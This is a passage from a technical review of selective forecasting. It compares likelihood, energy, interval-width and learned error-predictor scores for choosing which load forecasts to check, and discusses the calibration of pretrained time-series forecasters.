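A score with almost no information can get a low correlation error when most errors are small. For example, a test set of 1,000 forecasts might have 949 with e = 0.1, 49 with e = 0.5, one with e = 0 and one with e = 1. If a scoring model gives the highest and lowest log-likelihoods to two randomly chosen forecasts with e = 0.1, and gives the other 998 the same log-likelihood, corresponding to s = 0.1, its correlation error is 0.0095. This is lower than the best result in Thoma and colleagues' table, yet the score can't find the bad forecasts.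 Their plots show errors rising steeply towards the worst forecasts, so most values of e in their data are probably small too.

A random baseline should expose such a score, but the paper's baseline is a poor guide because it draws s uniformly between 0 and 1. This places many forecasts far from the small errors that most of them have. Shuffling the model's own likelihoods among the forecasts would be a better test, because it keeps their distribution and changes only which forecast gets which likelihood. For the almost constant score, shuffling would leave the correlation error at about 0.0095, which would show that the low value didn't come from ranking the forecasts correctly.

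The random baselines in the table are also too high to come from the published formula. Thoma and colleagues give 0.400 for the power data and 0.455 for the retail data. For a forecast with scaled error e, the average of (e − s)² over uniformly drawn s is

e² − e + 1/3

Since e is between 0 and 1, e² is never larger than e, so the average can't exceed 1/3. In a test set of at least 1,300 forecasts, the average would typically vary by less than 0.01 by chance.

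One possible explanation is that the baselines are average absolute differences, which would lie between 0.25 and 0.5. If Thoma and colleagues calculated the whole table that way, RECOWN's results are better than they appear. If they calculated only the baselines that way, the table exaggerates RECOWN's advantage over random scores. The capture rates don't depend on this formula, so they are better evidence that RECOWN's likelihood finds bad forecasts.

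### Comparison with simple rivals

Random checks are an easy baseline to beat. Thoma and colleagues compared RECOWN with another density model and with random scores, but not with simple measures that an operator could calculate in a spreadsheet. The obvious one is recent volatility, such as the standard deviation of the last week's load after subtracting its usual daily pattern. Another is the average error of the last few forecasts for the same substation.

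A simple score can work better than the model's own confidence. Jürgens and colleagues studied a network that identifies molecules from mass spectra by ranking a list of candidates. When success meant ranking the right molecule in the top 20, using only the length of the candidate list as the score gave a relative area of 0.39, where lower is better. The network's confidence in its top-ranked candidate gave 0.50, and the best of the more elaborate scores gave 0.32.

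*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that withholds forecasts when the forecaster's recent percentage errors have varied a lot. For one forecaster on monthly tourism series, withholding 20% of the forecasts by this rule reduced the average error from 0.288 to 0.255. A model trained to predict errors reduced it to 0.249, and the oracle reduced it to 0.214. For another forecaster on 203 quarterly series, the rule did better than the trained model when 5% or 10% of forecasts were withheld.

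The history of a series can indicate how hard it is to forecast, even without a record of past errors. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) uses this history to estimate the lowest squared error that a linear forecaster could achieve. All the forecasting architectures tested had larger errors where this estimate was high.

RECOWN's scoring model receives the same context, so its likelihood may largely measure volatility. The likelihood would still be useful, but the density model would then use a lot of computation to calculate something simple. An outsider could compare the likelihood with a simple measure of volatility on the ENTSO-E power data, but not on the retail data, which is confidential.

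### Ranking between series and within one

Some substations are always harder to forecast than others. A score can get impressive results by distinguishing those substations from the rest, even if it doesn't indicate which days will be bad. RECOWN's 75% capture rate could arise this way. Suppose 1,000 forecasts come from 100 substations, ten from each, and 38 of the worst 50 forecasts come from the same five substations. A fixed list of those five would flag 50 forecasts and capture 76% of the worst 50.

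Such a list has some value, since checking those substations finds bad forecasts. But the staff probably already know which substations are difficult, and the list would be the same every day.

The *AUROC*, a common measure of ranking, makes the difference between the two abilities easy to calculate. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad forecast looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect order gets 1. *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of language models' attempts at reasoning problems, splits it into two parts. In forecasting terms, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives

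pooled AUROC = λ · (AUROC within series) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC between series)

where λ is the share of good-bad pairs in which both forecasts belong to the same series.

A dataset might contain 100 forecasts for each of 50 volatile substations and 50 calm ones, with 20 bad forecasts at each volatile substation and 1 at each calm substation. A score that gives every forecast from a volatile substation the same high risk, and every other forecast the same low risk, has a pooled AUROC of 0.75. Its AUROC within each substation is exactly 0.5, because all forecasts there have the same score.

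Fewer than 1% of the good-bad pairs in this example come from the same substation. Ranking each substation's own forecasts perfectly, without changing any comparison between substations, would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.005. If each substation had only one forecast, λ would be zero and the pooled AUROC would not measure ranking within a series.

The gap can be just as large in real data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examined software agents that attempt the same tasks repeatedly. Its tasks correspond to our substations, and its runs to our days. A score based only on each task's overall failure rate had an AUROC of 0.945 when pooled across tasks and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Predictors that followed the run itself had pooled AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752, but only 0.498 to 0.542 within tasks. The pooled values alone would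 make those predictors seem able to recognise a failing run.

A baseline that scores each forecast by the average error of all the other forecasts for the same substation ranks that substation's forecasts backwards. If the errors are 1, 2 and 9, the averages of the others are 5.5, 5 and 1.5, so the worst forecast gets the lowest predicted error. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* points out that such a score always has an AUROC of 0 within groups. Using only errors from before the forecast avoids this, and those are the only errors an operator would have.

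Evaluations should report ranking within series separately from ranking between series. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) does this for networks that predict air pressure on car bodies. It uses Spearman's correlation for points on the same car and the area to the oracle curve for whole cars. The correlations ranged from about 0.55 to 0.73, so the uncertainty helped locate the errors on a given car.

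Inácio and colleagues remove the differences between series from the prediction target by converting each error into its percentile among the errors of the same series. The worst forecast for a calm series then gets about the same value as the worst for a volatile one, so knowing which series are volatile doesn't help predict the percentiles. On new forecasts for the series it had learned from, their model's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 with the actual percentiles. At least for these economic and business series, the recent past contained information about which forecasts would be unusually bad for their own series.

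Thoma and colleagues report only results pooled across series. They normalised their data, but this doesn't make every series equally predictable. Some of the retailer's roughly 4,000 products sell steadily all year and others sell in unpredictable bursts, and half a year of sales is enough to tell the two kinds apart. For the power data, they don't state how many load series the test set contains. Calculating the capture rate separately for each series, with the worst 5% of that series' forecasts as the target, would show whether RECOWN's likelihood can identify the bad forecasts within a series.

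## How density compares with energies, interval widths and learned error predictors

RECOWN can score forecasts with a true density because its sum-product network guarantees a total probability of 1. An ordinary neural network doesn't guarantee this, but it can assign each possible outcome an *energy*, a number that is low for likely outcomes and high for unlikely ones. Most selective forecasting work from 2025 and 2026 uses energies or predicts the error directly.

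### Energies and the missing constant

An energy E(y, x) defines a density through

p(y|x) = e^(−E(y, x)) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the *normaliser*, is the integral of e^(−E) over all possible outcomes. Taking logarithms gives log p(y|x) = −E(y, x) − log Z(x). An energy is therefore a negative log-density with a constant missing, and that constant can differ from one context to the next.

The missing normalizing constant doesn't matter when comparing forecasts within one context. For a Gaussian with a mean of 100 megawatts and a standard deviation of 5, the energy of a forecast y can be (y − 100)²/50. Changing the forecast from 100 to 110 raises the energy by 2 and lowers the log-density by 2. Control-room staff could therefore use energies to compare several corrections to the same forecast.

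The constant does matter when choosing which substation's forecasts to check. Suppose a second substation has the same mean but a standard deviation of 20, so its energy is (y − 100)²/800. Forecasts of 100 at both substations have zero energy, but their log-densities are −2.53 and −3.91. The difference in risk appears only in log Z. Adding 7 to every energy at one substation would leave its distribution unchanged, because Z would shrink to compensate, but would move its forecasts far up a checking list ranked by energy.

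Calculating Z for a 48-hour forecast, with each hour limited to ten possible values, would take 10⁴⁸ evaluations. *What are energy-based models and why are they interesting?* describes contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, as the most common way to avoid this calculation. The method lowers the energy of real outcomes and raises the energy of artificial ones generated from the model's current energies. Neither step requires Z. But adding 7 to both energies doesn't change the difference between them, so this training doesn't determine each context's constant.

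### The Time-Energy Model

*The Time-Energy Model* (Brusokas, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) uses energies to decide which forecasts to issue. Its system, TEM, works with any point forecaster that has an encoder, which condenses the context into a list of internal numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into a forecast. TEM adds layers that output an energy for a trajectory. The forecaster is trained on real outcomes as usual, and the energy layers are trained by contrastive divergence.

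A later version for pretrained forecasters, by Brusokas, Tirupathi and Pedersen, in *FiTEM*, uses the same training procedure and spells it out. The program makes an artificial trajectory by moving an existing one a small step towards lower energy and adding random noise. If E⁺ is the energy of the real trajectory and E⁻ that of the artificial one, the loss is

(E⁺ − E⁻) + λ((E⁺)² + (E⁻)²)

The squared terms stop the energies from growing without limit. They also put different contexts on a common scale, though not the scale of a log-density. Suppose the artificial trajectories came from a fixed distribution with density q(y|x), while real outcomes have density p(y|x). The energy that minimises the loss would then be

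E = (q − p) / (2λ(p + q))

which always lies between −1/(2λ) and 1/(2λ). It depends only on how common real outcomes are at that point compared with artificial ones. If the artificial trajectories spread out in proportion to the real ones, a quiet substation and a volatile one get the same energy at their forecasts. In practice the artificial trajectories change as the model learns, so this is an idealisation, but it suggests that a raw energy may be a poor guide to the size of the error.

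TEM uses *aggregated energy* instead of the raw energy. This is the average energy at random points around the forecast, minus the energy at the forecast itself. The subtraction cancels any constant specific to the context. A high value now indicates a narrow distribution. For the two Gaussian substations, with random noise of 1 megawatt, the aggregated energy is 0.02 where the standard deviation is 5 and 0.00125 where it is 20.

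The aggregated energy can also be misleading. For a Gaussian, its expected value doesn't depend on where the forecast lies, so a forecast of 110 at the first substation also gets 0.02, despite its larger expected error. Over several hours, it adds the reciprocals of the variances, which gives low-variance hours even more influence than they have on a density. In the earlier two-hour example, the forecast with variances of 4 and 0.01 gets 50.1, while the one with variances of 1 and 1 gets 1.0. The first forecast therefore appears fifty times sharper, even though its expected squared error is twice as large.

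Brusokas and colleagues report that TEM reduced prediction error by up to 49.1% on five forecasters and five standard datasets. They also report up to 87.0% lower error than other energy-based models. The 49.1% is hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't give the coverage, and a large reduction can come from a good ranking or from withholding almost every forecast. In the invented example of ten forecasts, a single ranking reduces the average error by 43% at 50% coverage, 57% at 20% and 71% at 10%.

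### FiTEM on pretrained forecasters

FiTEM's results include coverages. Brusokas and colleagues attached a small energy network to Timer and TimerXL, two forecasters that others had trained on large collections of time series. The energy network has three layers of 128 units and makes up less than 3% of the combined system. They trained it on 5% or 20% of the new dataset, and no training run took more than an hour. They tested it with the forecasters unchanged and after fine-tuning them on the same sample.

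The three datasets were daily exchange rates and two sets of hourly measurements from Chinese electricity transformers, known as ETTh1 and ETTh2. The table gives some of the reductions in mean squared error, averaged over the datasets, with the share of forecasts that the system really issued in brackets:

| Forecaster and share of data used | Target coverage 10% | Target coverage 50% | Target coverage 90% |
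|---|---|---|---|
| Timer, unchanged, 20% | 4.2% (27.9%) | 3.0% (70.0%) | −1.6% (98.0%) |
| TimerXL, unchanged, 20% | 56.4% (5.1%) | 18.8% (38.9%) | 2.9% (79.7%) |
| TimerXL, fine-tuned, 5% | 46.2% (23.6%) | 35.4% (39.7%) | 20.9% (69.0%) |
| TimerXL, fine-tuned, 20% | 22.9% (5.1%) | 11.8% (46.9%) | 11.3% (66.2%) |

The largest reduction, 56.4%, came from issuing about one forecast in twenty. At a target of 50%, the largest reduction was 35.4%, from issuing fewer than 40% of forecasts.

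The last two rows are difficult to explain. Withholding about three-quarters of TimerXL's forecasts reduced the error by 46.2% with 5% of the data, but withholding 95% of them reduced it by only half as much with 20% of the data. Brusokas and colleagues suggest that the energy network may have overfitted, although more data usually makes that less likely. The difference could also be due to chance, because each number is the median of three training runs and the spread between the runs isn't reported.

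FiTEM also depends on measured errors, which makes it a simple error predictor with energy as its only input. Before use, it divides the range of aggregated energies into intervals and calculates the average past error of the forecasts in each one. It then selects intervals, starting with the lowest error, until they reach the target coverage.

The printed selection rule issues forecasts whose aggregated energy is *below* a threshold, which in the Gaussian example would keep the widest distributions. Ranking the energy intervals by past error can correct this, because it works whether the safest forecasts have low, high or middling energies.

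### Structural energy

A set of sensors gives a forecaster another way to be wrong. Two neighbouring transformers may always warm up together, so a forecast in which one warms and the other cools is suspicious even if each curve looks normal. Xie and Alsinglawi built SASF (structure-aware selective forecasting) to detect such mismatches. It learns a table of weights A, in which A_ij is large if variables i and j tend to move together. The *structural energy* of a forecast for D variables is

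E = (1/D²) Σ A_ij Σ (ŷ_hi − ŷ_hj)²

where the inner sum runs over the time steps h of the horizon and the outer one over all pairs of variables.

With two variables, a single time step and a weight of 0.5 in each direction, forecasts of 1.0 and 1.2 have a structural energy of 0.01, and forecasts of 1 and −1 have an energy of 1. If the two real values are always equal, the second pair of forecasts must have a mean squared error of at least 1, whatever the shared value is. Xie and Alsinglawi prove a general version of this bound for outcomes with low structural energy.

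The bound works in only one direction, so low energy doesn't guarantee a small error. Forecasts of 1 and 1 have zero structural energy, but if the outcomes are 3 and 3, the mean squared error is 4. Raising both variables by the same amount, however large, leaves the energy unchanged, so e^(−E) has an infinite integral and can't be normalised into a density.

The energy can also penalise correct forecasts. The weights have no sign, so two connected variables that reliably move in opposite directions get a high energy even when the forecast is right. Doubling every normalised value quadruples the energy, so the score may partly measure how far a forecast is from average conditions.

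SASF trains the weights and the forecaster together, with three losses:

- The mean squared error of the forecast.
- The structural energy of the *real* outcomes, multiplied by an example weight that rises with the forecast's error.
- An *alignment loss*, equal to minus the correlation, within each training batch, between the forecasts' structural energies and log(1 + error).

SASF weights each example by the forecast's error divided by the batch average, limited to between 0.1 and 10. If the average is 0.5, an error of 5 gets a weight of 10 and an error of 0.05 gets 0.1. RECOWN's formula would give the same two forecasts weights of 0.04 and 400. SASF emphasises the hard cases because it is designed to learn which variables stay together when forecasting is difficult, and its limits prevent a single forecast from dominating a batch.

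### Structural energy against trajectory energy

Xie and Alsinglawi compared the structural energy with a TEM-style energy of the whole trajectory, using four forecasters and seven datasets (four sets of transformer measurements, plus electricity use, road traffic and weather). When they withheld half the forecasts, the structural energy left a lower error in 22 of the 28 combinations. It did best on the weather and electricity data. The results varied widely, as two forecasters on ETTh2 illustrate:

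| Forecaster | Nothing withheld | Half withheld by trajectory energy | Half withheld by structural energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.257 | 0.260 | 0.195 |
| TimesNet | 0.263 | 0.249 | 0.331 |

For PatchTST, withholding forecasts based on the structural energy reduced the mean squared error by 24%, while using the trajectory energy was slightly worse than withholding at random. For TimesNet, the half withheld based on the structural energy had a lower average error (0.195) than the half issued (0.331).

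Xie and Alsinglawi suggest that the structural energy fails when errors arise within single variables, or when one fixed set of weights doesn't suit the test data. Either may be true of TimesNet. But the real transformers are the same in both rows, so the cause must involve the forecasters or the training. Each cell in the table also comes from a single training run.

The comparison is also biased towards the structural energy. Xie and Alsinglawi trained the competing energy in their own pipeline, together with the forecaster and the structural weights. They ranked forecasts by its raw value, apparently without TEM's aggregation step, so the constants for different contexts may not have cancelled. In about half of the 28 combinations, using this energy to withhold half the forecasts left a higher error than withholding none. This is hard to reconcile with the reductions that TEM's developers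 report, and suggests that their own method would have performed better.

Repeated runs, with thresholds chosen on earlier data, cover a smaller set of cases: only ETTh1 and ETTh2, excluding settings in which some runs produced no usable comparison. The structural energy beat the trajectory energy in all nine runs with PatchTST and in seven of nine with the forecaster Autoformer.

### Ablations and simpler rivals

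An ablation removes one component of a system and measures how much worse the result gets. Xie and Alsinglawi did this for two forecasters and three datasets. The table gives the reduction in error from withholding half the forecasts, compared with withholding none:

| Forecaster and data | Full SASF | No alignment loss | No error weights | Fixed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, weather | 20.7% | −8.1% | 10.2% | −7.3% |
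| PatchTST, electricity | 15.1% | 13.3% | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| PatchTST, ETTh2 | 24.1% | −4.8% | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| Autoformer, weather | 20.5% | 1.2% | 18.9% | 0.9% |
| Autoformer, electricity | 9.8% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Autoformer, ETTh2 | 18.7% | −0.1% | 16.1% | −5.7% |

The average reduction is 18.2% for the full system and 1.6% without the alignment loss. Replacing the learned weights with ordinary correlations between the variables, which can't adapt to the errors, gives an average reduction of 2.5%. The electricity data is the only case where the structure finds bad forecasts nearly as well without learning from errors.

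The formulas suggest one reason for this. A variable can connect to itself without adding to the energy, so the loss on real outcomes favors putting all the weight on self-connections, which would give every forecast an energy of zero. The alignment loss rewards connections that help rank the errors.

Error weighting matters less, with an average reduction of 12.4% without it. When thresholds were chosen on earlier data, it added 0.3 to 6.3 percentage points.

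Xie and Alsinglawi also tried two simpler scores on the same six combinations. One was a network that predicts the forecast's error. The other was *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the forecaster several times with different units switched off and measures how much the forecasts vary. At 50% coverage, the remaining errors were:

| Forecaster and data | Structural energy | Error predictor | Monte Carlo dropout |
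|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, weather | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.158 |
| PatchTST, electricity | 0.172 | 0.183 | 0.174 |
| PatchTST, ETTh2 | 0.195 | 0.226 | 0.199 |
| Autoformer, weather | 0.190 | 0.214 | 0.196 |
| Autoformer, electricity | 0.263 | 0.281 | 0.279 |
| Autoformer, ETTh2 | 0.245 | 0.297 | 0.293 |

The structural energy ranked first in all six cases, though its lead over dropout was sometimes tiny. Both simpler scores beat the trajectory energy in five of the six. Dropout also beat the error predictor in five, so a network trained to predict errors is not always the best at it.

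### Interval widths

A forecaster that outputs quantiles, such as Toto 2.0, can be scored by the width of its 80% prediction interval, which is the distance between its 10% and 90% quantiles, without computing a density or an energy. For a Gaussian, this width is 2.56 standard deviations, so it ranks forecasts in the same order as density, variance and entropy do.

Interval widths also track expected squared error better than densities do in some of the cases where the two measures disagree. Widths are in megawatts, so an operator can add them up over the hours of a forecast. In the two-hour example, they total 5.4 megawatts for the uneven forecast and 5.1 for the even one. The uneven forecast does have the larger expected squared error, though the small gap in widths understates the difference. For the wind farm that either runs or shuts down, the width is 7.7 megawatts, close to the 8.1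 for a single Gaussian with the same variance, even though the two densities at the forecast differ 28-fold.

An interval width taken from the forecaster's own distribution is no more reliable than that distribution. Many point forecasters don't produce a distribution, so their users build intervals from recent errors. Inácio and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One takes the 90% quantile of the rescaled recent errors, and the other estimates the variance of the recent errors and assumes a Student-t distribution. Both did badly. On monthly tourism series, withholding the 40% of forecasts with the widest intervals raised one forecaster's average error from 0.288 to 0.325.

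Units may partly explain this. The errors in this study are percentages, but if the widths are in each series' own units, they will be largest for the series with the most tourists, which may be easier to forecast in percentage terms. The rule based on how much recent percentage errors have varied avoids this problem, and it reduced the error in the same test to 0.228.

### Predicting the error percentile

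The main method in that study predicts errors from the context, without using the forecast. Inácio and colleagues first ran each forecaster from many past dates and converted its errors into percentiles within each series. They also computed statistical, temporal and spectral features of the context for every date, then trained a set of decision trees to predict the percentile from those features.

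The contexts were short, covering twelve months for a six-month forecast and eight quarters for a four-quarter one. Because the predictor uses only the context, it can reject a case before the forecaster runs.

The rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 mentioned earlier were for series that the predictor had learned from. The researchers then moved the predictor from M3 to M1 (two collections of series from forecasting competitions) and from M1 to the tourism series. Without adaptation, the correlations fell, and the rule based on recent variation occasionally ranked forecasts better. Adapting the predictor with 30% of the new collection's forecast dates improved its correlation in every case.

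The table gives the average error in three of the new collections when each adapted predictor or rival rule withheld 40% of the forecasts. KAN and NHITS are the two neural forecasters in the study:

| Series and forecaster | Nothing withheld | Interval width | Recent variation | Predicted percentile | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly tourism, KAN | 0.288 | 0.325 | 0.228 | 0.215 | 0.172 |
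| Quarterly tourism, KAN | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.236 | 0.180 | 0.144 |
| Quarterly M1, NHITS | 0.120 | 0.103 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.031 |

Resampling the series confirmed that the predictor was closer to the oracle than every rival in all the transfer tests, except for NHITS on the quarterly M1 series, where its lead over the recent-variation rule could have been due to chance.

Ranking forecasts by predicted error percentile can put smaller errors ahead of larger ones, however. Suppose the 90th-percentile error is 1 megawatt at a calm substation and the median error is 5 megawatts at a volatile one. Staff who ranked by predicted percentile would check the calm substation first. An operator who cares about megawatts would need to convert each percentile back into an error, using that substation's own history.

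*Shapelets-Enriched Selective Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Tomar, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) also looks for warning signs in the series. Shapelets are short, characteristic stretches of a series, such as the steep drop when a wind farm shuts down. Pretrained forecasters do well on average on data they haven't trained on, but they can still handle particular patterns badly. A score based on shapelets could also give staff a reason for a warning by displaying the stretch of data that triggered it, which a single log-likelihood can't do.

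### Variation between training runs

A warning score is less useful if its quality varies between training runs. The clearest comparison of density with prediction error on this point is in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026), which tested both as ways to detect failures when robot arms set a table or sorted waste on a conveyor belt. The first score was the error of a model trained to predict how the objects would move. The second was the density of that model's internal representation of the scene, estimated by a normalising flow, with low density indicating a failure.

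They trained both versions five times and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if precision stays high as the capture rate rises. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five runs, in percent:

| Task | Prediction error | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Table setting | 80.0 ± 7.3 | 78.2 ± 11.7 |
| Waste sorting | 49.7 ± 4.0 | 48.6 ± 6.7 |

The averages are almost the same, but the density score varied more between runs in both tasks. Rolland and colleagues conclude that a flow fitted to such complicated representations depends strongly on the training run. Five runs are too few to establish that. On table setting, the ratio of the two variances is 2.6, but with five normally distributed results per method, it would have to exceed 6.4 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

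Density scores weren't unstable in general. In the main experiments, other density methods varied less across ten runs than methods that compare a movement directly with recorded demonstrations.

The scores were also calculated after the robots had moved, when the prediction error was already known. An electricity forecaster at 2 PM doesn't know the error yet and has to predict it. The study is therefore better evidence for repeating the training runs than for choosing either score.

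### What likelihood adds to a predicted error

When the forecaster is fixed and both scores are computed only from the context, a likelihood provides no information about the outcome beyond what is available to an error predictor. Ranking forecasts by likelihood also brings in the problems with units, quiet hours and two-peaked distributions described earlier, which a network trained to predict the total squared error in megawatts avoids.

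The experiments also suggest that most of the benefit comes from learning from errors. SASF lost nearly all its benefit without the alignment loss, and FiTEM converts its energies into average past errors before using them. The percentile predictor came close to the oracle in several tests without using a density. An operator who has years of past forecasts from one forecaster and only wants to choose twenty to check should probably start with a learned error predictor and compare it with recent variation in the errors.

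A density of outcomes is more useful than a learned error predictor when the forecaster changes. Suppose the density gives tomorrow's load a mean of 106 megawatts and a standard deviation of 5. The expected squared error is 25 + 36 = 61 for a forecast of 100 and 25 + 4 = 29 for a forecast of 104, whichever forecaster issued them. An error predictor trained on the old forecaster's mistakes may be wrong about the new one until new errors have accumulated. The density also gives a 21% chance that the load will exceed the cable's limit of 110 megawatts, which a predicted error doesn't provide.

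RECOWN's likelihood has neither advantage because it describes one forecaster's outputs, not the outcomes. An energy describes outcomes only up to an unknown normalising constant, so calculating an expected error or a probability from it requires drawing many samples. Normalised densities trained on outcomes, such as CircuITS's or DeepAR's, have both advantages, but only to the extent that they are accurate.

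A likelihood might still improve an error predictor as one of its inputs. This is plausible because an error predictor has few bad forecasts to learn from, while a density model can learn from every outcome, including ordinary ones. To test this, one could train the predictor with the context's features and recent errors, then train it again with the likelihood added. If the second version captures no more of the worst forecasts within each series, the likelihood isn't worth computing for this purpose. Neither Inácio and colleagues nor Xie and Alsinglawi tested a normalised density alongside their error predictors.

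## Calibration, thresholds and withholding part of a forecast

An operator who wants to withhold doubtful forecasts needs a cut-off as well as a ranking. The forecaster's own probabilities are an obvious basis for the cut-off, but they may not be *calibrated*. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of outcomes fall inside its 80% intervals. A forecaster can be calibrated without ranking its forecasts well, or the reverse.

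### Calibrated but useless, miscalibrated but useful

In a hypothetical example, half of an operator's forecasts have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, and the other half have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 3 megawatts. One forecaster can't tell the two halves apart and gives every forecast the same error distribution, an equal mixture of the two Gaussians. A second forecaster can tell them apart but reports half the true standard deviation for every forecast.

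| Forecaster | Stated standard deviation | Outcomes inside the 80% intervals | Average squared error after withholding the most uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture every time | 2.24 | 80% | 5 |
| Right order, half the spread | 0.5 or 1.5 | 48% | 1 |
| True distributions | 1 or 3 | 80% | 1 |

The mixture's 80% interval always extends 2.58 megawatts either side of the forecast. It contains 99% of the outcomes in the quiet half and 61% in the volatile half, for an average of 80%. The mixture's intervals at other levels also have the right coverage on average, because the mixture is the true distribution of all the errors pooled. But all its forecasts have the same width, variance and entropy, so the operator can only withhold at random. The second forecaster's intervals are far too narrow, but their widths rank the forecasts as well as the true distributions do.

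The same thing happens with yes-or-no answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has no calibration error, even though its right and wrong answers get identical scores. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), penalises this. It equals the calibration error, minus a term called *resolution*, plus a constant. Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies differ between forecasts with different stated probabilities. If a model is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.7, its Brier score is 0.21. If it instead gives 0.9 to half its answers and 0.5 to the other half, and is right 90% and 50% of the time on them, it is just as well calibrated, but its resolution is 0.04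 and its Brier score improves to 0.17.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found such a gap in real data. Three measures of a language model's confidence had calibration errors of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, differences that could be due to chance, but the measure based on consensus in the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the three measures covered partly different questions.

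Recalibration can't improve how scores rank forecasts if it applies the same increasing curve to every score. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), one such method, Platt rescaling, corrected most of the models' calibration error but did not change their ability to separate true from false hypotheses. In the same study, calibration carried over to unfamiliar subjects, but the ability to rank hypotheses did not.

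An operator who only wants to pick twenty forecasts can ignore calibration, but it matters when the operator needs to know the size of the expected error in megawatts. For example, a rule might withhold any forecast with an expected squared error above 4. The second forecaster gives the volatile half a variance of 2.25 instead of 9, so the operator would issue every forecast, even though the forecaster ranks them perfectly.

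### How well pretrained forecasters are calibrated

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained forecasters (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) on six datasets they had mostly not been trained on, covering online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. For each of nine quantiles, the researchers compared the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted quantile with the share that should have. The average difference, called the *probabilistic calibration error*, is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 at worst.

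The pretrained models had errors near or below 0.05 on every dataset except patents, where all the models did badly. They were better calibrated than two older methods, ARIMA and N-BEATS, whose intervals tended to be too wide. The form of the output made little difference, except that Gaussian outputs also usually gave intervals that were too wide.

Calibration was worse for long forecasts. Some models can predict only a limited number of steps at once, so they extend a forecast by feeding their own predictions back in as context. All the models that did this were overconfident at long range, especially when they predicted only a few steps at a time. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast long horizons without doing this, tended to be better calibrated.

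In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) found the same weakness in some newer models. They tested six models on second-by-second traffic counts from a Romanian junction, Poland's hourly electricity load and the daily price of an American share fund. On the traffic data, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated ten seconds ahead. Half an hour ahead, their 80% intervals should have missed 20% of the outcomes, but TimesFM's missed 93% and Moirai 2.0's missed 76%. Toto's miss rate was off by 7 percentage points, and those of Chronos-2 and TiRex were off by at most 6.

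The half-hour results, however, rest on only two forecasts, because the traffic recording lasts about two hours and the study's windowing scheme leaves room for no more. The Polish load data are more relevant to a grid operator and allow 17 forecasts even at the longest horizon, 28 days. On these data, the miss rate of TiRex's intervals was within 4 percentage points of the correct rate in every test. Chronos-2 was off by 17 points with 120 hours of context but only 4 points with 624 hours, so a longer history can improve the intervals as well as the forecast. Sundial's 80% intervals missed about 65% of the outcomes at every context length.

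The accuracy of a model's point forecasts was a poor guide to the calibration of its intervals. At 28 days, Moirai's point forecasts of the Polish load were still off by only 6.6%, close to Chronos-2's 6.4%. But outcomes fell outside Moirai's intervals by an average distance more than four times as large as at 12 hours.

The largest of the three studies, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations. It also shows how averages can hide errors. If 98% of outcomes fall below the 90% quantile in the first hour of a forecast and 82% in the last, the two hours together have exactly 90%, although neither is right. The study therefore calculates the error in three ways: pooled over all steps, separately for each step, and separately for different predicted values at each step. The last column of the table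 gives the change in the pooled error after recalibration, for the 42 configurations with enough data:

| Model | Pooled error | Error by step | Error by step and predicted value | Pooled error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 | −12% |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 | −16% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 | −40% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 | −51% |
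| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 | −62% |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 | −58% |

Calibration errors that depend on the predicted value are the most worrying for an operator, because they can change the ranking of forecasts. When one small Moirai model predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. If a load forecaster had the same fault, its intervals would understate the risk when it predicted high demand, and staff who checked the widest intervals first would get to those hours too late.

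The recalibration method used the earliest 20% of forecasts to learn which quantile labels were wrong, then corrected them in the later ones. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, for example, the correction raised the share of later outcomes inside Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Averaged over all the models, the reduction was 37% for the pooled error, 19% for the error by step, and 15% for the error by step and predicted value.

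The gains are smaller because the method applies one correction to all steps. In the example above, it can't lower the first hour's coverage without also lowering the last hour's. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that no single correction can reduce the average per-step error below half the amount by which it originally exceeded the pooled error. In the example, this limit is 0.04.

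### When language-model forecasters are right and wrong

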